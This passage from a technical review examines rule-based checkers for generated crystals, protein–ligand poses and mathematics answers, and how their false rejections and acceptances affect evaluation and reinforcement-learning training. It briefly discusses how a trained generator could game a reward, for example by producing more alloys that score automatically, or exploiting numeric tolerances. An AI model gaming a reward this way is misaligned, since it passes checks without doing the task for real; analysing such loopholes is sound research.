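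A separate result supports the new check more strongly. The check classified 97.1% of a sample of experimentally known crystals from the Materials Project as charge-neutral, so it makes few false rejections. Its rate of false acceptances is less clear. Betala and colleagues report a false-positive rate of about 1%, but this appears to be the 1.0% of structures that only SMACT accepted, which are possible false rejections by the new check, not false acceptances.

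### Stricter rules and rare oxidation states

Mastej and colleagues went in the opposite direction and made SMACT stricter. They counted how often each oxidation state of each element occurs in the ICSD, and added two adjustable thresholds. One removes states with fewer than a set number of occurrences, usually three. The other removes states that make up less than a set share, θ, of the element's occurrences. They applied increasingly strict versions to MP-20 and to 10,000 formulas from each of six generators trained on crystal databases:

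| Requirement (each row adds to those above) | MP-20 accepted | Generated formulas accepted, range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Charge neutrality | 96.5% | 93.1–97.3% |
| Electronegativity rule | 94.6% | 90.8–95.6% |
| Each state recorded at least 3 times | 93.2% | 86.8–93.1% |
| Each state at least 5% of its element's records | 78.1% | 59.3–76.2% |
| At least 10% | 73.6% | 53.4–71.5% |
| At least 50% | 59.7% | 41.8–54.9% |

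At the strictest setting, each element has at most one oxidation state left, and 12 of the 93 elements in the list have none. Manganese can then have at most one of the states +2, +4 and +7, so the rule must reject at least two of the three manganese oxides mentioned earlier, all of which exist. Mastej and colleagues found that this setting keeps only 50.2% of a set of structures from the ICSD, the database that supplied the counts.

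Even the 59.7% pass rate for MP-20 overstates how many crystals pass the strict rule's charge test, because the alloy option accepts all-metal crystals without testing their charges. If all-metal crystals make up at least 40% of MP-20, then at most about 20% of the dataset passed the charge test, which is at most a third of the crystals tested.

Results for perovskites are consistent with this estimate. Perovskites are a family of crystals with the general formula ABX₃, where A and B are usually metals. Mastej and colleagues considered those in which X is oxygen, chlorine, bromine or iodine, so the alloy exemption doesn't apply. They tested every combination of elements and compared the accepted formulas with experimentally reported perovskites in the Materials Project:

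| | Most permissive setting | Strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted formulas | 11,091 | 781 |
| Share of known perovskites accepted | 90.7% | 34.9% |
| Known perovskites as a share of accepted formulas | 5.4% | 29.4% |

These percentages imply that the number of known perovskites on the accepted list fell from about 600 to 230, while the number of other formulas fell from about 10,500 to 550. A chemist who can test only a few hundred candidates may prefer the shorter list, because known compounds make up a larger share of it. But the strict rule rejects almost two thirds of the known perovskites, and presumably many undiscovered ones that also depend on less common oxidation states. The 550 other formulas aren't necessarily false acceptances, since some may be perovskites that nobody has made yet.

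Mastej and colleagues argue that compounds with rare oxidation states tend to be harder to synthesise, and that users should choose the threshold according to the purpose of their search. They do not present the stricter settings as tests of whether a compound can exist. These settings change the target property from "this crystal can exist" to "this crystal uses common oxidation states". A rejected manganese oxide is therefore a false rejection for the original target but not for the new one.

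The strict settings also separate the models more clearly. With neutrality and electronegativity alone, all six score within four percentage points of MP-20. At the strictest setting, ADiT comes closest to the data with 54.9%, and CDVAE is furthest with 41.8%. A model that often reproduces known crystals will also reproduce their oxidation states, so a score close to the reference data doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned better chemistry. Betala and colleagues found that only 26.0% of ADiT's structures were new, compared with 62–71% for three of the other models.

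### Rejection and instability

Mastej and colleagues used the energy above the hull to test whether the rejected formulas were in fact worse. They calculated it for 58,469 structures from the six models, using a machine-learning approximation of quantum-mechanical calculations. Their reference energies did not include the Materials Project's corrections, so the oxidation-state guesses that changed the energy of Au₄Sb₈ could not affect the result.

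Under charge neutrality alone, the median energies of accepted and rejected structures differed by only 0.011 eV/atom. Under the strictest rule, the median was 0.063 eV/atom for accepted structures and 0.152 eV/atom for rejected ones. Mastej and colleagues classed structures less than 0.1 eV/atom above the hull as metastable, meaning that they might survive even if they are not the most stable form. By this standard, 38% of the accepted structures and 65% of the rejected ones were too unstable.

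The strict rule is still a poor substitute for the energy calculation. It accepted about 48% of the structures on average. If metastability is the target property, combining this with the two percentages above gives a false rejection rate of about 38% and a false acceptance rate of about 35%. Part of the energy difference may also be unrelated to charge balance. The accepted group includes the all-metal compounds, which would lower its median if they lie closer to the hull than other compounds.

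A simpler experiment by Betala and colleagues shows that charge balance alone does little to guarantee stability. They generated 2,500 structures by placing randomly chosen elements in known crystal patterns, in proportions that balanced the charges, and used an energy model to remove those that looked unstable. Their charge check accepted 99.0% of them, but only 15.9% were within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull when they measured the energies against the larger LeMat-Bulk collection.

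### Training a generator on the rule

Mastej and colleagues also used SMACT as a reward. They used GRPO to further train Chemeleon2, a crystal generator already trained on known structures, in three runs with different rewards. Each run lasted 400 updates and compared crystals in groups of 64. A penalty discouraged large departures from the model's original behaviour.

The *pass-or-fail reward* was 1 if SMACT accepted the formula and 0 if it did not. The *graded reward* depended on how common the oxidation states were. For a formula with *n* elements, it took the share *p* of each element's ICSD records that had the assigned state, and calculated the geometric mean:

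$$R = \left(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

If several neutral combinations were possible, the highest score counted. A compound of two elements whose oxidation states account for 90% and 40% of their respective records would score √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Single elements and all-metal compounds automatically scored 1. The third reward combined measures of novelty, uniqueness, energy and diversity, so it closely matched the metrics Mastej and colleagues used to evaluate the results.

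They measured the share of crystals that were metastable, the share that did not duplicate another generated crystal (unique), and the share absent from MP-20 (novel). The main score was the share that met all three conditions:

| | Before further training | Pass-or-fail reward | Graded reward | Reward based on evaluation metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastable | 32.8% | 33.0% | 43.1% | 40.9% |
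| Unique | 96.2% | 95.4% | 84.5% | 79.5% |
| Novel | 70.8% | 69.6% | 63.2% | 96.5% |
| All three | 7.6% | 7.0% | 9.1% | 26.0% |

The pass-or-fail reward rose from 0.834 to 0.940 and levelled off after 56 updates, but the crystals did not improve. Mastej and colleagues attribute this to the high starting value, since most formulas already passed and the reward did not distinguish between them. At an average reward of 0.94, a typical group contains 60 accepted crystals and four rejected ones. GRPO gives each of the 60 the same small positive score, whether it is stable or far above the hull. The model can learn to avoid rejected crystals, but the energy comparison suggests that this does little for stability, because passing the basic charge test was almost unrelated to it.

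The graded reward continued to give accepted formulas different scores. It rose from 0.538 to 0.849 over the plotted part of training and averaged 0.894 over the last 20 updates. The share of metastable crystals rose by about 10 percentage points, so optimising the rule also improved a property that the reward did not measure directly. Uniqueness and novelty fell, as one would expect from a reward that favours common chemistry.

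Most of the additional metastable crystals were duplicates or already known. Per 1,000 crystals, the graded reward produced 103 more metastable ones, but only 14 more that were also unique and novel. About 23% of the metastable crystals were unique and novel before the extra training, and 21% were afterwards.

The automatic score of 1 for all-metal compounds could also be an exploitable error. Other compounds with more than one element receive 1 only if every element is in its only recorded oxidation state, so a model could raise its reward by generating more alloys, whether or not those alloys can exist. None of the four measures in the table shows whether Chemeleon2 did this, but comparing the proportion of all-metal formulas before and after training would. The higher metastability suggests that the model was not simply producing impossible metal mixtures.

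The reward based on the evaluation metrics produced by far the most crystals that met all three conditions, partly because it directly rewarded novelty and uniqueness, which SMACT does not measure. It produced slightly fewer metastable crystals than the graded charge rule, even though it also rewarded low energy.

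## Physical plausibility checks and experimental protein–ligand structures

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, so drug designers need to know how a candidate molecule would attach. The small molecule is called the *ligand*, and its position, orientation and shape within the protein are its *pose*. Docking programs predict the pose in a protein whose structure is already known. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3 and the open-source Boltz-2, predict the protein's structure and the ligand's pose together. The reference label is an experimental structure from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), usually from X-ray crystallography, so it is based on measurement, unlike the computed structures in GEOM-Drugs.

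Researchers usually count a pose as correct if it lies within 2 ångströms (Å) of the experimental one. A single bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. The distance is a root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) over the ligand's *N* atoms other than hydrogen, where $d_i$ is how far atom *i* lies from its experimental position:

$$\mathrm{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2}$$

In *PoseBusters* (2023), Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane introduced a program of the same name that checks whether a pose is physically plausible. These are its main checks:

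| Check | A pose fails if |
|---|---|
| Identity | its formula, bonds or handedness differ from those of the real ligand |
| Bond lengths and angles | one lies more than 25% outside the range that RDKit calculates for it |
| Flatness | an atom in an aromatic ring or at a carbon–carbon double bond is more than 0.25 Å out of plane |
| Energy | its energy is over 100 times the average for 50 computed shapes of the same molecule |
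| Distance from the protein | two atoms are closer than 75% of the sum of their van der Waals radii (the sizes of unbonded atoms) |
| Overlap with the protein | at least 7.5% of the ligand's volume lies inside the protein |

A pose can pass on RMSD and fail PoseBusters, or the reverse. Suppose a predicted ligand has 25 atoms, with 24 exactly in place and the last one pulled 1 Å outwards along its bond. The RMSD is √(1/25) = 0.2 Å, which is excellent, but the bond has stretched from 1.5 Å to 2.5 Å, so the pose fails PoseBusters. If the whole ligand instead slides 3 Å into an empty part of the pocket, no bond changes and the pose passes PoseBusters, although the RMSD is 3 Å.

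The docking model TankBind placed 50 of 85 ligands within 2 Å of their experimental positions, but only five of those poses passed every physical plausibility check. A pose can be within 2 Å and still have bad geometry, and the checks don't test whether the ligand is in the right place, so the other 45 poses don't imply an error in the checks or the reference structures. A check directly contradicts a reference structure only when the experimental structure itself fails it.

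### Thresholds fitted to the reference structures

Reference structures rarely fail these checks, because Buttenschoen and colleagues chose thresholds that they would pass. The team used 85 complexes from the older Astex Diverse set and 308 newer ones that they selected themselves. All 308 pass the limits on bond lengths and angles, and all but one pass the limit on distance from the protein. For energy, earlier work had used a maximum ratio of 7, which 95% of the crystal ligands in a larger collection passed. Buttenschoen and colleagues raised the maximum to 100, which rejects one structure in each of their two sets. The choice of energy formula also matters less here than it did for GEOM-Drugs, because the limit is looser.

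The 308 structures had already passed a similar rule. During selection, Buttenschoen and colleagues dropped 450 of the 1,706 PDB entries then remaining because the PDB's ligand reports listed clashes between atoms. The high self-validation rate therefore results largely from how they built the set and chose the thresholds, so it can't confirm that the reference structures are right.

The checks are still a meaningful test of predictions. Each threshold is a single number that applies to every molecule, so it can't incorporate individual errors the way MiDi's valency list did. The thresholds are also loose, so a failure usually means something is badly wrong.

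### Geometry rules inside the experimental structure

The label also depends on the rule in another way. Crystallographers infer the positions of atoms from an X-ray experiment, which records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in different directions. They use these measurements to calculate a three-dimensional map of electron density, then fit a model of the atoms to the map. *Blending Experimental Electron Density Information to Protein-Ligand Interaction* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the result is usually a single set of coordinates, which doesn't show how well the data support each atom.

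For most proteins, the map is too blurred to determine every bond length. Refinement programs therefore usually minimise a sum of two terms:

$$E = w\,E_{\text{data}} + \sum_i \left(\frac{b_i - b_i^{\text{ideal}}}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

The first term measures how badly the model fits the diffraction data, and *w* sets its weight. The second is a *geometric restraint*, which penalises departures of each bond length $b_i$ from its ideal value, relative to a normal spread $\sigma_i$. Similar terms cover angles, flat groups and close contacts. Where the data are weak, the restraints largely determine the local geometry. A ligand can then have normal bond lengths and flat rings even if the crystallographer put it in the wrong place, so passing those checks is weak evidence that a deposited structure is correct.

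The restraints don't remove every deviation. In *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (2026), Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues found that bond angles in Boltz-2's predictions were closer to the ideal values than those in the experimental structures. The experimental deviations could be real strain or errors in the fit, and comparing the angles with ideal values can't show which.

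### Clashes in known structures

Clashes are common even in good structures. Buttenschoen and colleagues cite an earlier study that found them in 81 of 305 high-quality complexes (27%), and they themselves dropped 450 of the 1,706 entries (26%). Some of the close contacts are real, so these percentages measure how often the rule and the label disagree, not how often deposited ligands are wrong.

Contacts with metal ions are the clearest case in which the rule is at fault. A magnesium ion typically sits about 2.1 Å from an oxygen atom that binds to it. The van der Waals radii of neutral magnesium and oxygen are about 1.73 and 1.52 Å, so a 75% rule requires a distance of at least

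$$0.75 \times (1.73 + 1.52) \approx 2.4\ \text{Å}$$

and rejects a normal chemical contact. This is a scope error, since van der Waals radii describe atoms that are not bound to each other. Scarpellini, Shprints and colleagues (2026) report such false clashes from PoseBusters in *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps*. The original PoseBusters paper specifies smaller, covalent radii for inorganic partners, which would lower the limit for magnesium and oxygen to about 1.6 Å and accept the contact. The false clashes may therefore come from how the software classifies some ions. *AgenticPosesRanker* (2026), a system for ranking docked poses, avoids the problem by leaving metal ions out of its clash test.

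Physical plausibility checks can also have bugs. The developers of Boltz wrote their own validity checks, and Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues found a bug in the one for flatness. Fixing it raised the measured validity of Boltz's predictions, so the bug had been causing false rejections.

In other cases, the deposited structure is flawed or incomplete. Buttenschoen and colleagues excluded two PDB entries, 7X48 and 7UYC, because the ligands had bad conformations. They excluded two more because the crystals contained mixtures of mirror-image ligands, which the PDB lists under different identifiers. Some entries record several alternative conformations of the same ligand, and the benchmark keeps only the first, so a prediction that matches one of the others could count as wrong.

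A ligand's recorded pose can also be right for the crystal but wrong for the protein on its own, if a neighbouring copy of the protein helped to hold the ligand in place. Buttenschoen and colleagues removed 120 of the remaining 428 ligands because they lay within 5 Å of such a copy.

### Electron density as an arbiter

The measured data can settle many of these disagreements. Crystallographers use the *real-space correlation coefficient* to compare the map density around a ligand with the density the fitted atoms would produce. A value of 1 is a perfect match. Buttenschoen and colleagues required at least 0.95, which cut the number of candidate entries from 3,800 to 1,849, while Park and colleagues accepted values down to 0.8.

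The density around the two atoms helps show whether a suspected clash is real. If both atoms lie in strong, well-defined density, the contact is probably real and the rule is too strict. If the ligand atom has little density around it, or another orientation fits the density better, the label is probably wrong. The map may also show two partly occupied positions, in which case the atoms that seem to clash may never be present at the same time.

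The map partly depends on the label. The experiment measures the amplitudes of the scattered waves but not their phases, and crystallographers usually take the phases from the fitted model. A wrongly placed ligand can therefore create some of the density that appears to support it. To check for this, crystallographers often leave the ligand out of the model, recalculate the map and see whether density still appears in its place. Even then, nitrogen and oxygen look much alike at ordinary resolution, so crystallographers sometimes have to use chemical rules to decide which way round a group goes.

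Park and colleagues provide some evidence that the maps contain information missing from the coordinates. They trained two otherwise identical networks to predict how strongly ligands bind, one on coordinates alone and one on coordinates plus density. The correlation with measured binding strength was 0.593 without density and 0.654 with it. Density improved the ranking of ligands more where the atomic positions were less certain.

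Repeated predictions could help to choose which structures to examine. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) analysed sets of 25 poses from seven models. Among the sets in which every pose matched the experimental structure, an average of 5.5% contained no pose that passed PoseBusters. If only one model fails this way, it has probably learned bad geometry, but if several models fail the same check on the same ligand, the rule or the deposited structure is worth re-examining.

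### Energy minimisation after prediction

Developers can also use the rule to correct predictions. The simplest way is to adjust the atoms of a finished pose to lower its energy. When Buttenschoen and colleagues did this with the protein held fixed, the number of plausible poses rose considerably for four of the five deep-learning methods they tested, but the two conventional docking programs, AutoDock Vina and Gold, did not improve. The effect on position varied. For one pose from the model Uni-Mol, the distance from the experimental position fell from 2.0 to 1.1 Å as its rings flattened. For a valid pose from Vina, the distance rose from 1.9 to 2.2 Å, which changed the pose from correct to incorrect.

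Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues tested minimisation with Phenix, a crystallography program. Validity reached only 88.1%, and a score from 0 to 1 for agreement with the distances between atoms in the experimental structure fell by 0.022, with the largest drops among the most accurate predictions. Minimisation also can't easily correct a ligand's handedness, because the atoms would have to pass through a high-energy arrangement to reach the mirror image. In *PoseX* (2025), Jiang, Li and colleagues tested 23 docking methods and found that minimisation removed most clashes, but that co-folding models still had problems with handedness, except for Boltz-1x, which applies physical rules while it builds the structure.

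### Steering during prediction

Boltz models start from random atomic positions and remove noise in many small steps. At each step, the model estimates the finished structure. *Steering* measures how badly this estimate violates constraints such as bond lengths, handedness and minimum distances, and nudges the atoms to reduce the violations. It also runs several candidates in parallel and favours those with fewer violations. Steering doesn't require the experimental structure, because the constraints follow from the ligand's chemical formula and standard atomic radii.

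Cai, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *AtomSteer*, compared Boltz-2 with and without this steering on 301 PoseBusters complexes. Their percentages imply these counts:

| | Within 2 Å, unsteered | Further away, unsteered | Within 2 Å, steered | Further away, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by PoseBusters | 199 | 39 | 251 | 48 |
| Rejected by PoseBusters | 53 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

With steering, validity rose from 79.1% to 99.3%, and the share of poses that were both valid and within 2 Å rose from 66.1% to 83.4%. The number of poses within 2 Å hardly changed, going from 252 to 253. Steering repaired the geometry of ligands that were already in roughly the right place. Without steering, 84% of the accepted poses and 84% of the rejected ones were within 2 Å, so on this benchmark, passing the checks was unrelated to positional accuracy.

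Many of the original rejections were nevertheless correct. A ligand with the wrong handedness is a different molecule, and steering raised the share of ligands with the right handedness at every centre from 73.4% to 100%. All 301 complexes were public before Boltz-2's training cutoff, which may have inflated its positional accuracy. StereoBench contains 1,103 complexes whose ligands have double bonds with a fixed arrangement. On this set, steering raised validity from 51.0% to 91.7% and the share within 2 Å from 63.2% to 64.5%.

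PoseBusters checks only whether the groups at each end of a double bond are on the correct sides, so a pose can pass even if the bond's twist differs from the experimental value. In StereoBench, more than 99% of the poses from most steering methods pass this check. Cai, Jäger and colleagues also measured the share of poses in which the twist of every double bond was within 10° of the experimental value, which was 59.6% without steering and 59.5% with it. Their own method, AtomSteer, corrects the twist directly and reached 79.1%. Some of this gain may come from the refinement restraints, which push double bonds in the experimental structures towards the same flat geometry.

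Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues used the Boltz checks, which also count clashes between protein chains, and took the best of five predictions. On 164 PoseBusters complexes with several chains, steering raised validity from 50% to 100%, while the share of ligands within 2 Å went from 62.1% to 60.3%, a change within the statistical uncertainty. In one failure they describe, steering moved all five predictions to the same physically valid but incorrect pose. Their alternative makes small geometric corrections in the last 40 of 200 steps. It also reached 100% validity and left the share within 2 Å unchanged. The perfect score was expected because the corrections enforce nearly the same constraints that the checks test. Separate tests of bond geometry and atomic packing found no new damage.

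Including validity in the score can change which model ranks first. Scarpellini and colleagues report a comparison on 196 recent complexes in which AlphaFold 3 reproduced protein–ligand contacts better than Boltz-1x, scoring 76.1 against 71.3. But 93.7% of Boltz-1x's poses were valid, against 66.3% for AlphaFold 3, and Boltz-1x had more poses that were both valid and within 2 Å (62.2% against 53.5%). Higher validity doesn't always mean more poses that meet both criteria, though. When *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) added a reward learned from measured binding strengths to the physical constraints, the share of poses that met both rose by 2.7 percentage points, even though validity fell by 6.5.

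For some newer models, the validity check makes little difference. *Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025) reports that its co-folding model placed 85.9% of ligands within 2 Å on the Runs N' Poses benchmark, taking the best of five predictions, and 85.2% when predictions also had to be valid. Pearl's training data include many artificial complexes generated with physics-based methods, so physical rules helped produce some of its training labels.

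Steering can correct only the errors its constraints cover. Scarpellini and colleagues built a faster version of Boltz-1 and steered it with the constraints from Boltz-1x. Both their model and Boltz-1x often twisted bonds that should be flat, which they attribute to the shared constraints.

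## Mathematics checkers that reject correct answers

For a mathematics checker, the reference label is the recorded answer to the problem, and the target property is equivalence to that answer. Recorded answers can also be wrong, but that is a separate fault, covered in the next section.

### From a response to a verdict

Most checkers work in three steps. A typical example is Math-Verify, an open-source checker from the company Hugging Face. A copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms describes the steps:

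1. *Extract the answer.* The program searches the response with a list of text patterns, starting with the most specific answer formats. If a pattern matches several times, the program tries the last match first. It keeps the first match that it can convert in step 2.
2. *Convert it to a common form.* Math-Verify turns the answer into an expression for SymPy, a symbolic algebra program. Simpler checkers only tidy the text, for example by deleting spaces.
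3. *Compare it with the recorded answer*, as text, as a number or as an algebraic expression.

Each step can cause a false rejection. To test extraction, Xin put "The answer is" in front of correct answers, and three checkers accepted 28%, 40% and 49% of these answers. Xin does not count the rejections as errors, because a checker might not be advertised as removing surrounding text.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an answer that fails in conversion. The recorded answer is −4*n*i, with the imaginary unit i in upright type, and the model wrote −4*in*, with the *i* in italics. The order of the factors should not matter to an algebra program, so the more likely cause is that the converter treated the upright and italic i as different symbols.

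In an example from Huang and colleagues, the checker fails to recognize that two answers are equivalent. The problem is to find the number of points where the diagonals of a polygon with *n* sides cross. The recorded answer is $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four of the *n* corners, and the model gave *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24. A program that doesn't support this notation may read $C_n^4$ as the fourth power of a variable called $C_n$.

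The result can even depend on which software is installed. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, includes reward code for a set of competition problems that compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed. Otherwise, the code trims the spaces and compares the text, so 1/2 and 0.5 no longer match. Such differences also affect published results. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the company re-scored all 3,751 models on its public leaderboard because the earlier mathematics evaluation was broken.

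### Rewriting correct answers

Xin's audit tests checkers on rewrites that can't change an answer's meaning. It began with 4,990 reference answers. Of these, 2,990 came from existing datasets, and Xin generated the other 2,000 to cover forms that are rare in those datasets, such as sets and intervals. A program then applied 43 kinds of rewrite, including some meant to change the answer, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations.

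About 114,000 of these verdicts concern rewrites that preserve the meaning and that the checker claims to handle:

| Checker | Rewrites tested | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project | 28,570 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Three-stage checker (text, then numbers, then SymPy) | 31,266 | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX mode (the default) | 31,266 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
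| Math-Verify, plain-expression mode | 22,953 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

LaTeX is the code in which models usually write formulas. The second column shows that the checkers were tested on different inputs, because they are meant to handle different kinds of answer, although Xin describes the 41-point range as a spread on identical inputs. The comparison is fairer for rewrites that only change spaces, line breaks or punctuation, because all four checkers were tested on the same 15,704 of these. Plain-expression mode rejected 50.0%, LaTeX mode 37.2% and the text normaliser 4.4%, while the three-stage checker gave no verdict on 4.4%.

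Xin also found that the two modes of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 rewrites. More than 8,000 of those were of kinds that plain-expression mode isn't meant to handle, so many of the disagreements come from the user choosing the wrong mode. Papers rarely state which mode was used, so readers can't easily tell whether a paper made this mistake.

Changes to spaces and punctuation account for 93.0% of the failures in LaTeX mode and 74.1% in plain-expression mode. These changes make up half of the LaTeX-mode tests, which inflates their share, but they would account for most failures anyway because LaTeX mode fails on only about 3% of the other rewrites. An earlier Hugging Face guide reported that one evaluation program accepted about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed the failures to difficulties in parsing LaTeX. Xin's results suggest that much simpler repairs, such as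 removing a final full stop, would prevent most of the failures in the test.

It is less clear how many failures they would prevent in practice. Models don't produce all the rewrites equally often, and many put the final answer in a marked box that excludes the sentence's full stop. The results also depend on the choice of reference answers. Without the 2,000 generated answers, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%. Xin says the order of the checkers stays the same, but the top two actually change places, with the three-stage checker first at 88.3% and the text normaliser second at 87.8%.

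The three-stage checker accepted every rewrite on which it reached a verdict. All its failures were crashes or other errors in reading the input, so fixing them requires a better parser rather than a better comparison method. About half of the failures came from the 2,062 unreduced fractions, and the checker returned no verdict on any of the 634 rewritten sets. A training program still has to assign a reward when the checker crashes, and a reward of 0 penalizes the model as much as a false rejection would.

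Treating crashes as rejections can also make a checker look better than it is. A checker that crashes on every set never accepts a wrong one, so its false acceptance rate for sets appears to be zero. Xin therefore reports *coverage*, the share of inputs on which a checker returns a verdict, separately from its error rates.

### Whole numbers within a relative tolerance

Checkers that compare numbers usually allow a small difference, so that a rounded decimal can match an exact answer. The three-stage checker accepts an answer *a* when its relative distance from the recorded answer *b* is at most one part in ten thousand:

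$$\frac{|a-b|}{|b|} \le 0.0001$$

If the recorded answer is π, the rule accepts 3.1416 and rejects 3.14. For whole numbers, the permitted error grows with the answer. The rule rejects 1,001 for 1,000, a relative error of 0.001, but accepts 10,001 for 10,000, a relative error of exactly 0.0001. At 1,000,000 the permitted error is 100, so the rule accepts 200 wrong whole numbers.

Xin changed 1,287 correct answers by one. The three-stage checker rejected all 1,081 changed answers below 10,000 and accepted all 206 that were 10,000 or more, so its overall false acceptance rate of 16.0% doesn't represent either group. The other three configurations rejected every changed answer. The three-stage checker could also reject them all if it required whole numbers to match exactly.

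This false acceptance is systematic, but a model would find it hard to exploit because its answer must be within 0.01% of the correct one. At most, training might teach a model to approximate large numbers instead of calculating them exactly. Xin ran no training experiments, so the audit can't show whether this happens.

### Error rates on real responses

Huang and colleagues measured how often checkers misjudge answers written by models. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 responses. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide whether each response matched the recorded answer. Two people checked 1,000 of its judgments, including some on a fifth dataset of general science problems, and agreed with it closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

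They report *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *recall*, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. The false rejection rate is one minus the recall. On responses from one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, precision was at least 98% for every checker and dataset, but recall varied widely:

| Dataset | Recall of verl's checker (mainly text matching) | Recall of Qwen-Math's checker | Recall of Math-Verify |
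|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 35% | 58% | 47% |

Huang and colleagues give an average false rejection rate of 14% for mathematics, which matches the rate for verl's checker, the simplest of the three they tested. The other two rejected only 7–8% of correct answers on the four mathematics datasets. Correct answers from stronger models were rejected more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to hard problems that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers are more complicated to check.

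The two sets of results don't support Xin's claim that the rejection rates in the audit are a lower bound on the rates for real outputs. Math-Verify in LaTeX mode rejected 20% of Xin's rewrites but only about 7% of the correct mathematics answers that Huang and colleagues collected. The versions and settings may have differed. Even so, a rewriting test is better suited to finding faults than to estimating how common they are, because it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound unless the rewrites are as common in the test as in real answers.

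In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined only the answers that a checker had rejected. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to write four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, and checked the responses with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in training software. It rejected about 226,000 responses that contained a properly marked final answer. Two language models then re-examined these rejections, and a response counted as correct only if both accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. They did not report a similar check of the remaining rejections, so they may have missed some correct answers.

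The 38.5% is easy to misread, and the paper's own abstract presents it as a share of all the responses. It is a share of the rejections. A false rejection rate would instead divide the 87,000 by the number of all correct responses. If the checker accepted nearly all of the other responses, and they were correct, the rate would be about

$$\frac{87{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000-226{,}000+87{,}000} \approx 10\%$$

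The true rate is higher than this estimate if many responses had no marked answer. Still, the estimate is close to Huang and colleagues' results and well below 38.5%.

Differences in wording caused the most false rejections in this audit. For example, the recorded answer was "any odd number of participants" and the model wrote "odd". Differences in formatting were the second most common cause, and differences in notation, such as (−∞, −5) for *k* < −5, were the third. Xin's test gives more weight to changes in spaces and punctuation because a program can guarantee that they preserve the meaning, whereas a person has to judge whether "odd" is a sufficient answer.

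Some of the judgments are also debatable. Xu and colleagues count 1.3% as equivalent to a recorded answer of 1.27%, and 85.71 as equivalent to 600/7. A teacher who asked for an exact value would mark both wrong, so the share of false rejections depends partly on how much rounding counts as correct.

### A test set made of disagreements

Aggarwal and colleagues report a far larger gap between a rule and a model. Their test set, Principia VerifyBench, contains only cases in which Math-Verify disagreed with OpenAI's model o3, which they used as a judge. Math-Verify agreed with human labels in 5.95% of these cases, and o3 agreed in 94.05%.

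The problems have complicated answers, such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. Aggarwal and colleagues sampled 100 answers that Math-Verify accepted and o3 rejected, and another 100 for which the verdicts were reversed. Two people labelled each answer, and the 168 on which they agreed became the test set. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

| | Humans: equivalent | Humans: not equivalent |
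|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify accepted, o3 rejected | 5 | 88 |
| Math-Verify rejected, o3 accepted | 70 | 5 |

Exactly one of the two was right in each case: Math-Verify 10 times and o3 158 times.

The result shows that o3 is usually right when the two disagree, but not how accurate either is overall. If they disagreed on 50 of 1,000 ordinary answers and were both right about the rest, Math-Verify would judge 953 correctly and o3 997. If they instead disagreed on 500, Math-Verify would judge 530 correctly and o3 970. Aggarwal and colleagues don't report how often the two disagreed. They note that the way they built the set works against Math-Verify, and they limit their conclusion to cases where the two disagree.

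Because of the equal sampling, the results also don't show which kind of error is more common. Half of the original sample came from answers that Math-Verify had accepted and o3 had rejected. Such answers may be rare, so the 88 false acceptances don't necessarily contradict the high precision that Huang and colleagues measured. They do show that Math-Verify makes errors in both directions on complicated answers.

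*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) built a test set that did not depend on Math-Verify's verdicts. It has 1,000 problems, each with one correct and one wrong response, and people checked the labels. Math-Verify was right about 83.6% of the responses with numerical answers, 72.0% of those with algebraic expressions, 19.4% of those with multiple-choice answers and 8.6% of those with text answers. A checker that rejected everything would score 50%, so false rejections alone can't explain the two lowest scores. The evaluation may have counted a missing verdict as an error even when the response was wrong, a confusion that Xin's coverage measure avoids.

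In a second set from Yan and colleagues, the selection favoured the rule instead. The set contains 1,000 responses on which five language models had split three to two, which put the language models at a disadvantage. Math-Verify scored 76.2% on numerical answers and 83.0% on expressions, better than any of the language models they tested. In addition, 71% of the responses were wrong, which helps a checker that rejects too many answers.

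### Training with and without a repair

Xu and colleagues tested how false rejections affect training. They used GRPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 difficult problems, all of which had produced false rejections. In one version, Prime Verifier alone supplied the reward. In the other, TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model they had trained on the judgments of larger models, re-examined every answer that Prime Verifier rejected and could accept it.

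| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rule alone | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
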